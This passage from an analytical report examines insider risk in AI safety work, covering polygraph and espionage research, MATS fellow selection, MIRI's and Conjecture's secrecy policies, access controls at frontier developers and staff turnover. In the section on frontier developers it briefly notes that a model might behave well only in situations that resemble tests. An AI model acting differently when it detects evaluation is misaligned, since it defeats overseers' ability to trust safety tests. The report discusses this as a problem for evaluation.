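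The National Research Council doubted that real polygraph screening would work even as well as in its example. Nearly all the research concerned specific incidents, such as a mock theft, where the examiner and the examinee both know what would count as a lie. Screening questions are vaguer. An examiner might ask whether an employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person, and the employee may honestly not know. An employee who had mentioned a failed method to an outsider without seeing why it mattered could sincerely deny leaking anything.

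The committee thought polygraphs might still deter wrongdoing and prompt confessions, because people believe they work. It also warned that managers who trusted polygraphs too much could relax other precautions. The committee knew of no better test that could follow a doubtful polygraph result, as doctors have for medical screening. The US Department of Energy, whose laboratories had prompted the study, later cut its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

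### When people turn

A check at hiring can find only what is already there. Most American spies whose histories researchers have studied seem to have turned later.

The most direct evidence comes from Project Slammer, in which psychologists and counterintelligence specialists interviewed 30 convicted spies at length. According to Fischer's *Espionage*, an article for the Defense Department's security staff, none had taken a sensitive job intending to spy. They started later, sometimes years later, typically when they were already vulnerable and ran into debt, bereavement or trouble at work. Thomas Dolce, a civilian army employee, did most of his spying during the three years his wife was dying of cancer. William Kampiles, who stole a CIA manual, thought a frank talk with someone outside his office might have stopped him.

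Prisoners have a reason to describe their crime as a lapse under pressure. Interviews with spies also cannot show how many loyal employees had the same troubles. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, avoided the first problem by relying mainly on press reports, court records and other public sources on 209 offenders. At least a third had trouble with debt in the six months before they began spying. An immediate financial crisis appeared to set off the spying in 8 per cent of cases, and a conflict at work or with someone else in a further 8 per cent. The true shares may be higher, because the sources often did not cover such matters. About half of the 67 who began in 1990 or later were 40 or older at the time.

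Some spies have the motive before they are hired. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Rita Velazquez in 1983, when she was a graduate student, and she later worked for several US government agencies. She recruited a fellow student, Ana Belen Montes, who became the top Cuba specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency and passed information to Cuba for 17 years. Their training in Cuba included practice polygraph tests. The applicants most important to screen out may therefore be the best prepared for screening.

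People can also become a security risk when they lose or leave a job. Herbig describes Jeffrey Charlton, a Lockheed engineer who resented the terms of his retirement in 1989, took classified papers on navy programmes with him and later tried to sell them for $100,000. Brian Orr, a computer engineer at an air force laboratory, lost his access to secret work in 2011, retired, and took technical data on the network that controls military satellites. A job interview would not have revealed what either man later did.

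In a 2006 study summarised by Herbig, Band and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared spies with insiders who had sabotaged their employers' computers. They found that stressful events, including discipline by the employer, often made an attack more likely. Colleagues could often have seen worrying behaviour beforehand, and in many cases the organisation had missed or ignored broken rules.

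If most motives appear after hiring, even a good round of vetting beforehand is not enough. An employer that stays in contact with its staff has many more chances to notice a change. Britain's periodic reviews of security clearance are a weak substitute for this contact, since a crisis can begin and end between them. But supervision also has a base-rate problem, because many loyal people are in debt or getting divorced. A manager who treated everyone in these situations as a suspect would be wrong nearly every time, and might create the resentment he feared.

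Fischer concluded that employers should help staff in trouble and encourage colleagues to step in. No experiment in these studies shows that this prevents spying, but it does little harm to innocent people who are wrongly suspected. It depends on people speaking up about a colleague, which Herbig notes they are reluctant to do. In a team of 30, where colleagues are often friends, staff may notice more problems but be even more reluctant to report them.

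### The MATS selection data

Evidence from AI safety itself is scarce. The most detailed is an unsigned, first-person analysis of how MATS (2026) chooses its research fellows, dated 10 May 2026 and published on a different website from MATS's own. The writer probably worked for MATS or with its cooperation, because the analysis uses applications, mentors' evaluations and an alumni survey from several cohorts, and gives advice on designing the next selection round. Its figures of about 120 fellows and 100 mentors for summer 2026 match MATS's own page, but it describes the summer programme as having just started, while MATS scheduled it for June. The analysis is best read as an insider's working document, useful for its broad patterns, and not as an official evaluation.

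About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, and selection had three stages:

- Applicants described their background and chose a field, such as technical research or policy, and a language model graded an initial screen.
- Language models scored the remaining applications against set criteria. For technical research, the score combined research skills, technical skills and "soft skills", and roughly the top 600 went through.
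- Applicants chose particular research groups, which reviewed and ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more people on a waiting list.

Mentors' ratings were not available for this cohort, so the evidence on later performance comes from earlier ones. Information in the applications accounted for 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts, equivalent to correlations of about 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. Publication record was the most consistent predictor. References from AI safety organisations helped applicants get in, but did little to improve predictions of mentors' ratings once other information was included.

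Scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, were a good predictor of who got into MATS but had a correlation of about zero with mentors' later ratings, in three cohorts. The author recommends giving the test little or no weight. Range restriction may explain part of this result. If MATS admitted mostly people with high coding scores, the differences among them might matter little, even if the test had usefully screened out applicants who could not program.

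MATS's mentor ratings are only weak evidence of a fellow's commitment. According to *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, mentors rated fellows on "mission alignment" as well as on their skill in the field, research execution and knowledge of AI safety. But the ratings rose and fell together, and a single general impression accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the variation. A mentor who was pleased with a fellow's experiments may have marked the fellow up on everything. The "mission alignment" rating therefore would not let an employer tell a committed but weak researcher from a skilled one who would leave for the highest salary.

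According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, MATS wanted to know whether applicants were working on AI safety "for the right reasons". It asked how long they had been involved and which courses or organisations they had taken part in. It also asked them to rank the risks from AI, and gave up to 100 points for agreement with a reference ranking. The main analysis calls this a cheap and effective screen, but it screened for applicants who would appeal to the research groups. A well-read applicant with no intention of staying in the field could score full marks, and a committed one who disagreed with the reference ranking would lose points.

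About 394 applicants took an exercise in judging research ideas, which was accidentally the closest thing to a test of trustworthiness. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* mentions a separate label, "Cheated", for applicants whom assessors flagged for misusing AI tools. Employers would like to know whether applicants follow rules when unsupervised. However, the label depends on assessors detecting the misuse, and the main analysis does not examine whether people who broke the rule went on to behave badly. Neither the selection process nor the mentors' ratings measured discretion.

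### From shops and spies to research teams

The largest body of data comes from shops, but it is the hardest to apply to research teams. Shops can count the money missing from the till, and their staff misbehave often enough for misconduct to be studied, whereas a research team may never find out that a former member described its unpublished method to a new employer. Integrity tests may not be worse for skilled work, since Ones and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 with misconduct in complex jobs, higher than in simple ones. But this result came from only 21 correlations and 2,246 people. Ones and colleagues had not expected it and could only guess at the reason.

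Studies of spies are closer to the problem because they involve secrets, but their subjects knowingly committed serious crimes, most often for money. A safety researcher who joins a frontier developer usually breaks no law and may believe that the move will do good. The finding that motives change after hiring probably still applies, perhaps more strongly, because a researcher can change employer or change his mind about AI risk without a personal crisis. Warning signs from those studies, such as debt and divorce, are poor clues to who will accept a job offer or leak a result on principle.

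The base-rate arithmetic applies to any group, but nobody knows how many members of AI safety teams would leak or how accurately any test could identify them. A small organisation cannot estimate these figures by itself. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 between test scores and later conduct at the usual significance level, it would need data on about 85 hires, or about 460 for a correlation of 0.13. MATS takes in enough fellows to collect such data within a few years, but it would first have to ask mentors whether each fellow had kept promises and confidences.

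## Limiting what each researcher knows and shares

An employer who cannot tell which recruits will keep secrets can limit what each one knows. The usual method is compartmentalisation, which gives each person only the information their own work requires. An employee who leaves can then reveal one project instead of all of them.

An organisation that stops publishing but shares everything internally depends more on good hiring, because each employee then knows things that outsiders do not. MIRI put itself in roughly this position in 2018, having hoped in 2012 to hire only people it could trust with dangerous designs.

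### MIRI's nondisclosed-by-default policy

In November 2018 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced that most of the institute's results would remain "internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI would usually release a result only if it expected a specific benefit for safety. The institute had begun looking for a new way to build AI whose workings people could understand from the start, and it did not plan to publish the technical details soon.

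Soares gave five reasons for the policy:

- MIRI was in a hurry to reduce the risk of human extinction.
- Its half-formed ideas would be of little use to other people. Soares compared them to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electromagnetism, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell had turned them into equations.
- Researchers would find the important ideas sooner if they did not have to explain their work or defend their intuitions to a wide audience.
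- A better understanding of AI might also help people build more powerful AI, and researchers thought more freely when they did not have to worry about this.
- Even when such a worry turned out to be silly, it was better to examine it before publishing an idea than before mentioning it to a colleague.

The first three would apply just as well to harmless research. None of the five concerns a dishonest recruit or a colleague who leaves.

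The case for caution was that it is hard to tell where a theoretical idea will lead. Soares gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so the user knows how large the error can be. It makes calculations more reliable but never faster, and if MIRI's results were like that, it should publish them widely. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering the machine learning methods that can. MIRI could not tell in advance which of the two its results would resemble, and Soares thought finding out might take a very long time. He conceded that the danger was smaller if AGI was close, since nobody would have time to turn the theory into new capabilities.

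MIRI had some experience of checking results one at a time. Anna Salamon, a member of its board, said that it tried "paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction is a method of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, and Salamon noted that the work contained no practical engineering.

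Soares's most unusual argument was that this caution inhibited researchers' thinking. He and others had noticed that they flinched from ideas whose consequences they had not yet examined. MIRI therefore tried closed rooms and retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would get out without going through a tedious approval process they all supported. Researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely there. MIRI did not report comparing the work they produced with and without the rule, and a few days away from e-mail with like-minded colleagues might have had a similar effect.

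Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would get less scientific feedback from visitors and researchers elsewhere, and donors would find it harder to judge whether its work deserved support. Other researchers would lose the benefit of its ideas, though this did not worry him much. He hoped to offset some of the harm to recruitment, but thought MIRI would probably feel the full effect of most of the other drawbacks. He still expected research to go faster overall.

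The harm to recruitment matters most for an organisation with secrets. The policy made a bad hire more damaging, and by reducing joint projects with outsiders, it also removed some of the best evidence for avoiding one. MIRI was also trying to grow. It had previously needed mathematicians whose taste in research closely matched its own, but the new programme could use good engineers from many backgrounds. More people would therefore learn the secrets, and MIRI would be less selective about their taste in research.

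### What became of the research

Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the unpublished research that had most excited him had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. The programme was always unlikely to succeed and might have failed even if MIRI had published the research. But because outsiders could not examine it, they could not tell whether the idea was wrong or whether early criticism would have rescued it.

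Critics came to see this as the policy's main fault. One wrote on a forum for the effective altruism movement, which funds much AI safety work, that in some research areas nobody knew what MIRI had tried or why it had not worked. MIRI staff had described their general mistakes but, as far as the critic knew, had not published detailed explanations of why particular technical approaches failed. Other researchers could then either repeat the mistakes or take MIRI's judgement on trust. The critic also suspected that people were keeping unusual ideas to themselves because they assumed MIRI had already tried them privately.

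The risk of showing rivals which approaches to avoid is a weak reason to withhold this account of a failure, because MIRI was looking for an alternative to the methods that developers were already using with great success.

MIRI became more open in 2022. That May it published *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which Yudkowsky had written in 2017. Asked under the post why it was appearing now, MIRI's Rob Bensinger said that staff had wanted to release it for years but had never produced a revision they liked. He said MIRI was now less sure of the best way forward and thought franker discussion would help. Yudkowsky and Soares also had more time to write because they were no longer concentrating on alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Bensinger hoped that hundreds of people would try hundreds of different approaches.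 Those people could have chosen their approaches better if they had known which ones MIRI had ruled out.

At the start of 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It now thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time, and wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. That June it parted with its agent foundations team, which studied the mathematics of how an AI should reason when it is itself part of the world it reasons about. According to MIRI (2024), senior staff had considered changing the team's focus or sponsoring it as an independent group. A MIRI employee said the leadership did not have enough hope in this research to keep supporting it, though the employee was glad it existed. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated"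 the team and that the process leading to the decision had taken up much of his research time that year.

Much of the work was public, and secrecy does not seem to have been the reason for closing the team. Its published papers helped members when they had to look for grants. A researcher who had spent the same years on the unpublished programme would have had much less to show funders.

MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024. When it sought donations from the public at the end of 2025, a reader asked for a list of its recent projects and their costs. For any project too dangerous to describe, the reader suggested giving the general type of work and the hours spent on it. An employee replied that people slightly overestimated how much MIRI had withheld for fear of speeding up AI. The employee said this fear was the reason for the policy of withholding research,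 but that MIRI published no full list of projects and costs because it wanted the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one in detail. The employee's personal view was that the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, although it had produced essentially nothing.

The reply fits what Soares wrote in 2018, when only some of his reasons concerned danger. But MIRI mostly lacked results for several years, so the reply also bears out the fear its readers had in 2012 that donors couldn't tell hidden results from a lack of results.

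### Secrets between colleagues

MIRI had also begun keeping some information from its own researchers before it announced the 2018 policy. Jessica Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) describes the period around 2017, when Taylor was a researcher there. Many of her colleagues were working on secret projects about which she learned almost nothing. MIRI told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, since someone on a secret project might have to admit that they were on one. Researchers were supposed to talk to an executive instead, who would put people with similar projects in touch.

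Taylor also wrote that people discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, saying that open discussion would bring it closer. She thought constant warnings of this kind had harmed her mental health. Soares replied that she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but had misunderstood some conversations. His example concerned MIRI's plans for AI, not its rules on secrecy.

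Readers of Taylor's account disagreed about the rule against asking. One thought it made no sense to keep secrets from MIRI researchers, who presumably understood the danger better than most people. Another accepted that colleagues might need to keep some secrets, but pointed out that this rule concealed only who was working on a secret project, which wasn't enough information for anyone to build an AI.

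The fullest account of how such rules affect research comes from a small team that MIRI set up in September 2022. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), a LessWrong dialogue, Kwa and several teammates describe a year of trying to learn Soares's way of thinking about how minds work. Soares met them for about four hours a day, one week in six. He withheld most of his specific ideas because they were close to insights that could make AI more powerful. According to Kwa, Soares saw some benefit in sharing them, but thought that good researchers would manage without them and that the team's chance of success was too low to justify the risk.

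Team members could share their own ideas with outsiders freely, but needed Soares's permission to share his. In practice they could not separate the two, because they had joined to absorb his approach and almost anything they thought of might owe something to him. They would have had to trace where an idea came from before mentioning it, which Kwa said strongly discouraged them from sharing anything. When they eventually talked to Buck Shlegeris, who had once helped MIRI recruit, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left the project earlier had he heard them sooner.

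A member of the team later explained the reasoning in terms of expected value. Suppose sharing ideas carries a fixed 15 per cent chance of greatly speeding up capabilities, whether or not the project succeeds. If the project has a chance *p* of success, a success is worth *B* and the speed-up does harm *C*, then sharing is worthwhile only if:

*p* × *B* > 0.15 × *C*

This assumes that the project would achieve nothing without sharing. A team with a 10 per cent chance of success should then share only if the good from success would be at least 1.5 times the harm from the speed-up. At 1 per cent, the good would have to be at least 15 times the harm. As the same person observed, it is hard to tell a 10 per cent chance from a 1 per cent chance in research like this, so the calculation can justify almost any policy. The 15 per cent was also only an assumption. Kwa thought the team had too little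 evidence that its ideas would spread to OpenAI and do harm there, and would have preferred to work openly until it had impressive results, then become secretive.

His teammate Jeremy Gillen thought the rules were basically reasonable and said he had learned more in six months than at any other time in his life. But he too called the project a failure by the standard of solving any part of the alignment problem. He estimated that poor communication between Soares and the team had slowed the work by a factor of about two, but did not say how much of this was due to secrecy. The researchers were also inexperienced, and the problem was extremely hard. Kwa thought only that full access to Soares's ideas would have made success more likely.

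Another participant in the dialogue had heard a related complaint from former MIRI employees. Managers had asked them to build one component without telling them what it was for, so they could not judge which design compromises would matter. The participant compared this to the film *Oppenheimer*, in which Manhattan Project scientists insist on seminars across teams because they cannot think clearly about the bomb without seeing the whole problem. General Groves gives in, but limits who may attend.

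### Yudkowsky's adequate project

In the AGI project that Yudkowsky described, secrecy supplemented careful screening rather than replacing it. In a summary shared in 2017, which Bensinger quoted beneath the post, MIRI also called for enough resources, a heavy emphasis on alignment and a "security mindset", roughly the habit of looking for hidden assumptions that could make a design fail. MIRI did not believe any existing project met all the requirements.

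The summary also required developers to understand what problem each part of their system was solving and why the parts would be safe in combination. They had to state and check every assumption behind this account. So at least some people must see the entire design, which limits how much such a project can divide knowledge among its members. Yudkowsky's rule on keeping results inside the project would not stop one of those people from taking the design elsewhere.

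### Conjecture's access lists

Conjecture, a London company that works on AI alignment, adopted rules for dividing knowledge among its staff in July 2022. It expected some employees to come across ways of making AI more powerful during safety research. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) covers only such information. Its examples include code that trains AI systems faster and even Conjecture's interest in someone else's published technique, since revealing that interest could draw attention to the technique.

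Staff must label each project secret, private or public:

| Level | Who may know | How more people may learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals on a written list | The project leader and members discuss each new person. A coordinator settles objections and can veto anyone. The whole project can become private if the coordinator and every member agree. |
| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture's staff or part of the alignment community | Every member must agree to publication, as must a strong majority of trusted outsiders. |
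| Public | Anyone | Conjecture assumes that it can never take the information back. |

The coordinator is Connor Leahy, the chief executive, who has access to every secret and private project. Anyone may ask to start a project as secret, and Leahy must justify a refusal. Staff on secret projects may say that they are working on one but nothing more, and should pass on the details in speech rather than in writing when they can. Deliberate leaking leads to immediate dismissal, while honest mistakes normally do not. Leahy decides whether a leak was deliberate, unless he is the suspect, when a colleague decides.

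The written lists are especially useful when somebody leaves. Conjecture keeps the names of people who have moved off a project, so it can look up which secrets a departing employee knows. MIRI's 2018 announcement described nothing similar. The preference for speech makes the lists less informative, because they record who knew about a project but not what they were told.

One reader complained that the policy explains how to handle dangerous information but, apart from a few examples, not how to recognise it. Project leaders and Leahy have to judge that themselves. The policy also relies heavily on Leahy's discretion. Conjecture acknowledges that much depends on trust in its senior leaders and applies the same penalties to them, but a chief executive would still know the information after being dismissed.

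### Frontier developers and their safety staff

A frontier developer's most valuable files are its models' weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone who copies a model's weights can run it. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it announced that access to weights would require authorisation from two people. This makes it harder for one dishonest employee to steal a model, but it does not stop anyone from remembering how the company trained it. The security standard Anthropic was applying also did not cover theft by sophisticated insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that handle the weights, so the company still had to rely on their honesty.

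The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had also limited which employees could learn about sensitive algorithms and new products, a practice known as "tenting". While OpenAI was developing its reasoning model o1, staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office.

Such rules can keep safety staff from learning what they need to know. For example, a researcher might test whether a new model will deceive its users and find that it never does. That result would be much less reassuring if the training team had used very similar tests to train the model, because the model might have learned to behave well only in situations that look like tests. A researcher without access to the training project would not know to ask whether this had happened. They also could not warn anyone about a dangerous project without knowing that it existed.

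A company can deal with this by letting a few safety reviewers see everything. In a company with 60 researchers and six secret projects, there are 360 cases of one person knowing one secret if everyone knows about every project. If each researcher knows about only one project, there are 60. Adding three reviewers who know about all six brings the total to 78, which is still less than a quarter of 360. But the reviewers, who make up about 5 per cent of the staff, account for 23 per cent of those 78 cases.

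The company could vet three people far more thoroughly than 63, and keep in closer touch with them afterwards. It would have to choose them well, since each could reveal all six projects. It would also be asking for discretion from the employees most likely to discover something they believe the public should know.

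## How many staff leave, and where they go

A company that lets a few reviewers see every secret project needs to know roughly how long such people stay. Most published figures on staff turnover cover whole companies. A few rough counts exist for safety researchers, but there seem to be none for most safety non-profits.

### Retention at AI companies

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through online profiles, measured two-year retention rates at AI companies, meaning the share of recruits who still worked there two years after joining. The rate was 80 per cent at Anthropic, 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta as a whole. If people left at a steady pace, Anthropic lost about 11 per cent of its remaining recruits each year and Meta 20 per cent.

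Anthropic's lead over DeepMind is too small to mean much. Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 during 2023 (Pasricha, *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*). Only people who had joined by about the spring of that year could have completed two years when SignalFire published. If the 80 per cent describes roughly 100 people, chance could easily have shifted that figure by eight percentage points in either direction. OpenAI already had 375 employees in February 2023, so chance is a less likely explanation for the 13-point gap between it and Anthropic.

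SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. If these ratios compare numbers of people, they partly reflect the companies' sizes. OpenAI had about 770 employees in late 2023, so if it and Anthropic had each lost the same share of their staff to the other, the ratio would still have been about 2.6 to 1.

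These early recruits are now a small part of Anthropic. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, reported from the company's share prospectus that it spent $1.7 billion on employees in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per person per month, which implies a staff of about 5,300. Many of them have also become rich since Anthropic's shares began trading. Palazzolo, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, asked whether they would now leave, but the retention figures are too old to tell.

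SignalFire (2026) reported attrition of about 9 per cent among engineers at 12 large technology companies, against about 13 per cent for sales and design staff, but published no new retention rates for AI developers. If those are annual rates, engineers at the large companies left slightly less often than Anthropic's recruits had. But the 9 per cent includes long-serving engineers, whereas the 2025 figures cover people's first two years, when they are usually more likely to quit.

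In November 2026, the investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that the median Anthropic employee had been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*. Short tenure in a growing company need not mean that people are leaving. If a company doubled its staff every nine months and nobody left, half its employees would have been there for less than nine months.

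### Hires and departures at DeepMind

The newest figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left, but in the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. The table shows Zeki's ratios alongside SignalFire's retention rates.

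| Company | Still employed after two years | Researchers and engineers hired per departure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

DeepMind is close to the top in one column and at the bottom in the other. Some of this difference may be a real change, since Zeki's figure is more recent and several well-known researchers left DeepMind in the summer of 2026. But the ratio of hires to departures also depends heavily on how fast a company is hiring. Suppose two companies each begin the year with 100 researchers and lose 10. One grows by 152 per cent, Zeki's annual figure for Anthropic's research and engineering staff, so it hires 162 people, or 16 for each departure. The other grows by 27 per cent, as DeepMind did, so it hires 37, or fewer than four for each departure.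 Both companies lost the same number of people, which is the figure that matters to an employer worried about secrets.

According to Zeki's data, 25 per cent of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. So at least 60 per cent joined a direct competitor.

### How analysts reconstruct careers from online profiles

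Companies rarely publish their turnover, so analysts infer it from people's profiles on sites such as LinkedIn. For example, in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) started with about 535 million employment records in 58 countries. They labelled a job as AI-related if its title or description contained any of 213 terms. They counted a move when someone's next job was at a company with a different parent, and dated it by the start of the new job.

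Each step can introduce errors. Someone who quits and does not update her profile still looks employed, which makes retention seem higher than it is. Jobs without a usable title or description were counted as unrelated to AI. Li and colleagues ended their analysis in 2022 because the records of job moves became less complete after that. They also covered only publicly traded companies, which left out OpenAI and Anthropic, and counted DeepMind as part of Alphabet. SignalFire and Zeki do cover these developers, but for the later years in which Li and colleagues found their own records less complete. SignalFire warns that dates on LinkedIn can be inaccurate or incomplete, and Zeki acknowledges that it may miss people who have little public information about them.

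None of the three sources separates safety staff from everyone else, and job titles would not be enough to do so. A MATS survey of its former fellows quoted one who was about to join Anthropic as a "Member of Technical Staff" to do safety research. Zeki counts people with that title as researchers or engineers, but the title does not show whether they work on safety or on making models more powerful. SignalFire's retention rates cover an even broader group, including recruiters, lawyers and sales staff. Recruitment and human resources alone accounted for 9.2 per cent of employees at six AI developers SignalFire examined in 2026.

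### Safety staff at OpenAI

The best-known count of departing safety staff comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024. In an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, August 2024), he estimated that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of AGI and about 16 remained. Those who had left included Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had jointly led the "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder.

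These staff left much faster than OpenAI's overall retention rate would suggest. With 67 per cent of recruits staying for two years, a group of 30 should lose about four people in eight months. By Kokotajlo's count, this group lost about 14, mostly during 2024. A company's overall rate can therefore be a poor guide to retention on its safety team, at least in a bad year.

The estimate is still one critic's recollection, and OpenAI defended its safety record in reply without giving a number. It is also unclear who counts as working on AGI safety. Kokotajlo said some who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work, and others at the company worked on the safety of its existing products.

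An earlier count, by Howie Lempel in a LessWrong comment, covered the seven members of OpenAI's main alignment team at the end of 2020, when Anthropic's founders left. When he wrote, four were still at OpenAI and none had gone to Anthropic, although many people think of Anthropic's founding as the departure of OpenAI's safety researchers. Lempel left out researchers who studied the inner workings of models. He noted that the result might look different if he gave more weight to senior people, or included people outside technical safety research who had drawn the company's attention to the danger.

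Since 2024, journalists have named many people who left but have not counted those who stayed. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* lists the main departures up to July 2026:

- Leike left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the superalignment team.
- Miles Brundage, who led work on readiness for AGI, left that October.
- Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health, left about a year later.
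- Josh Achiam's "mission alignment" team closed in February 2026. He became the company's "chief futurist" and resigned in July.
- Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, announced his departure a few days after Achiam's.

OpenAI then merged safety and research under a new vice-president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). In October it dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). A retention rate would not distinguish these dismissals from resignations.

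The list shows that OpenAI has repeatedly lost the people in charge of safety, but not what share of its safety staff has left. Five prominent departures would be a small share if the company now had 200 safety researchers, but nearly a third if it still had 16. A count of departures can also miss moves within the company. Achiam stopped running a safety team five months before he left OpenAI.

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes a consistent pattern of departing staff with an interest in safety going to Anthropic or new ventures. Individual cases fit this pattern only loosely. Schulman, for example, joined the start-up of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, in February 2025 (*Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*). SignalFire's ratio shows that engineers in general are moving from OpenAI to Anthropic, so a safety researcher who does the same may be following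 that wider trend.

### Where people trained in AI safety go

Fellowships offer another way to count, because they know whom they trained. The broadest dataset covers 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS and the policy-focused GovAI. Its compiler, who posted it on an effective altruism forum, estimated that about 4.5 per cent, or around 30 people, worked at frontier developers but not on their safety teams. This low figure is the closest thing to a count of the outcome Muehlhauser feared.

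It is also a quick estimate. The compiler used AI tools to extract people's careers and judged by eye, without a formal definition, who worked in safety. The 647 included people still on a fellowship, who had not yet had a chance to move on. Another 11 per cent of the total went on to a further fellowship, so some of those who stayed in the field may still have been in training. People outside safety teams were not necessarily doing capabilities work, since developers also employ policy and security staff. The estimate does not show how many of the 647 were on developers' safety teams, where they could move to capabilities work without changing employer.

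In its call for applications for summer 2026, MATS stated that about 80 per cent of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. It had trained 446 fellows, so that would be about 357 people. The 80 per cent figure does not separate alumni at non-profits from those at AI developers, and it appears in an advertisement for the programme. MATS has also published surveys that help in judging how reliable the figure is.

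In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46 per cent) replied. Of these, 49 per cent had a job or internship in alignment or in controlling AI systems, and another 29 per cent did alignment research independently. Only one person (1.4 per cent) reported working on capabilities.

A 46 per cent response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom 85 did not reply. The share of all alumni working on alignment would be 36 per cent if none of those 85 did, and 90 per cent if all of them did. The true share is probably nearer the top of that range than the bottom, but someone who has moved to capabilities work has an obvious reason to ignore a survey from a safety programme.

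The number working on capabilities was uncertain. In a correction, MATS listed three alumni who had chosen that category, two of whom had replied too late to be included in the statistics. One worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a huge body of text. Another described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", and the third was helping start-ups meant to improve AI safety. The work of at least two of the three therefore doesn't fit well into a simple division between safety and capabilities.

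A survey in the third quarter of 2025 drew 123 replies, a response rate of about 28 per cent if all 446 fellows received it. According to the analysis published by MATS, the respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni. In the most recent group, 94 per cent appear under "AI safety org" and 100 per cent under "frontier lab", so the two categories must overlap, and the analysis does not define "frontier lab". Readers therefore cannot work out from it what share of alumni work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

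### Non-profits, government institutes and pay

No one seems to have published a count of how many people leave METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research or UK AISI, or of where they go. Outsiders know about individual cases, such as the three people who left Epoch AI together. A single year's departure rate would not be very informative for organisations this small, since one resignation from a staff of 20 is 5 per cent. Several organisations could pool their figures over a few years, which would also avoid identifying anyone.

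Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, an advert for a post at UK AISI, asks for people who can join for at least 24 months. That is the same period SignalFire uses, and it suggests the institute expects some staff to leave soon afterwards. People also move from developers to government. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

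Such people presumably took a large pay cut. The Tech Nation advert lists total pay of £65,000 to £75,000 at one grade and £85,000 to £95,000 at the next. At the higher grade, UK AISI advertises a civil service salary of £42,495 and makes up the rest with a "technical talent allowance". At $1.30 to the pound, Anthropic's average monthly cost per employee is about £82,000, close to a year's total pay at that grade.

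This comparison exaggerates the gap for a typical researcher. Anthropic's figure is what employees cost the company, which can include shares and benefits as well as salary. It is also an average, so a few very large pay packages raise it. UK AISI pays more at more senior grades, and salaries are lower in London than in San Francisco. Even if the true difference is a third of the apparent one, an experienced civil servant could still earn several times as much by moving. No comparable public figure exists for the safety non-profits as a group.

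High pay does not reliably keep people. Meta had the lowest retention rate of the four companies SignalFire compared, and one researcher it had reportedly recruited with a package worth more than $1 billion left after a year, according to Kabir. Some people will also accept low pay. In the 2024 MATS survey, 30 per cent of respondents would have joined the programme without a stipend, though giving up three months' income at the start of a career is much easier than giving up most of one's earnings for twenty years.

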